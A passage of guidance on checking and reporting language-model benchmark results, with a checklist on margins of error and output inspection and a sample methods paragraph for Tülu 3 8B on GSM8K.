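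5. **Compare the gain with its margin of error.** If the authors tried several checkpoints, prompts or seeds, ask how many and how they chose.
6. **Read some outputs.** Take 20 answers marked wrong from each model. If a tenth of a model's "wrong" answers are really right, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one.

If the outputs aren't available, the sixth check is the most useful thing to request, because it can uncover faults in the template, length limit and extraction rule at once.

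A paper with little space can give the essential details in a few lines and put the rest in a permanent online archive. For Tülu 3 8B on GSM8K, the authors could fill in the missing values and write:

> We ran the final Tülu 3 8B once on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The prompt used the model's chat template, with eight examples solved step by step as earlier turns. We used greedy decoding with a limit of N tokens, which X% of answers reached, and scored the last number in each answer by exact match. We ran this model and every baseline with the Tülu 3 task in OLMES, revision R. The archive contains our configuration, library versions, prompts, outputs and scores.

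This takes fewer than 90 words. A paper that reports ten benchmarks needs to state the shared details only once, and can list the number of solved examples, the length limit and the metric for each benchmark in a table.
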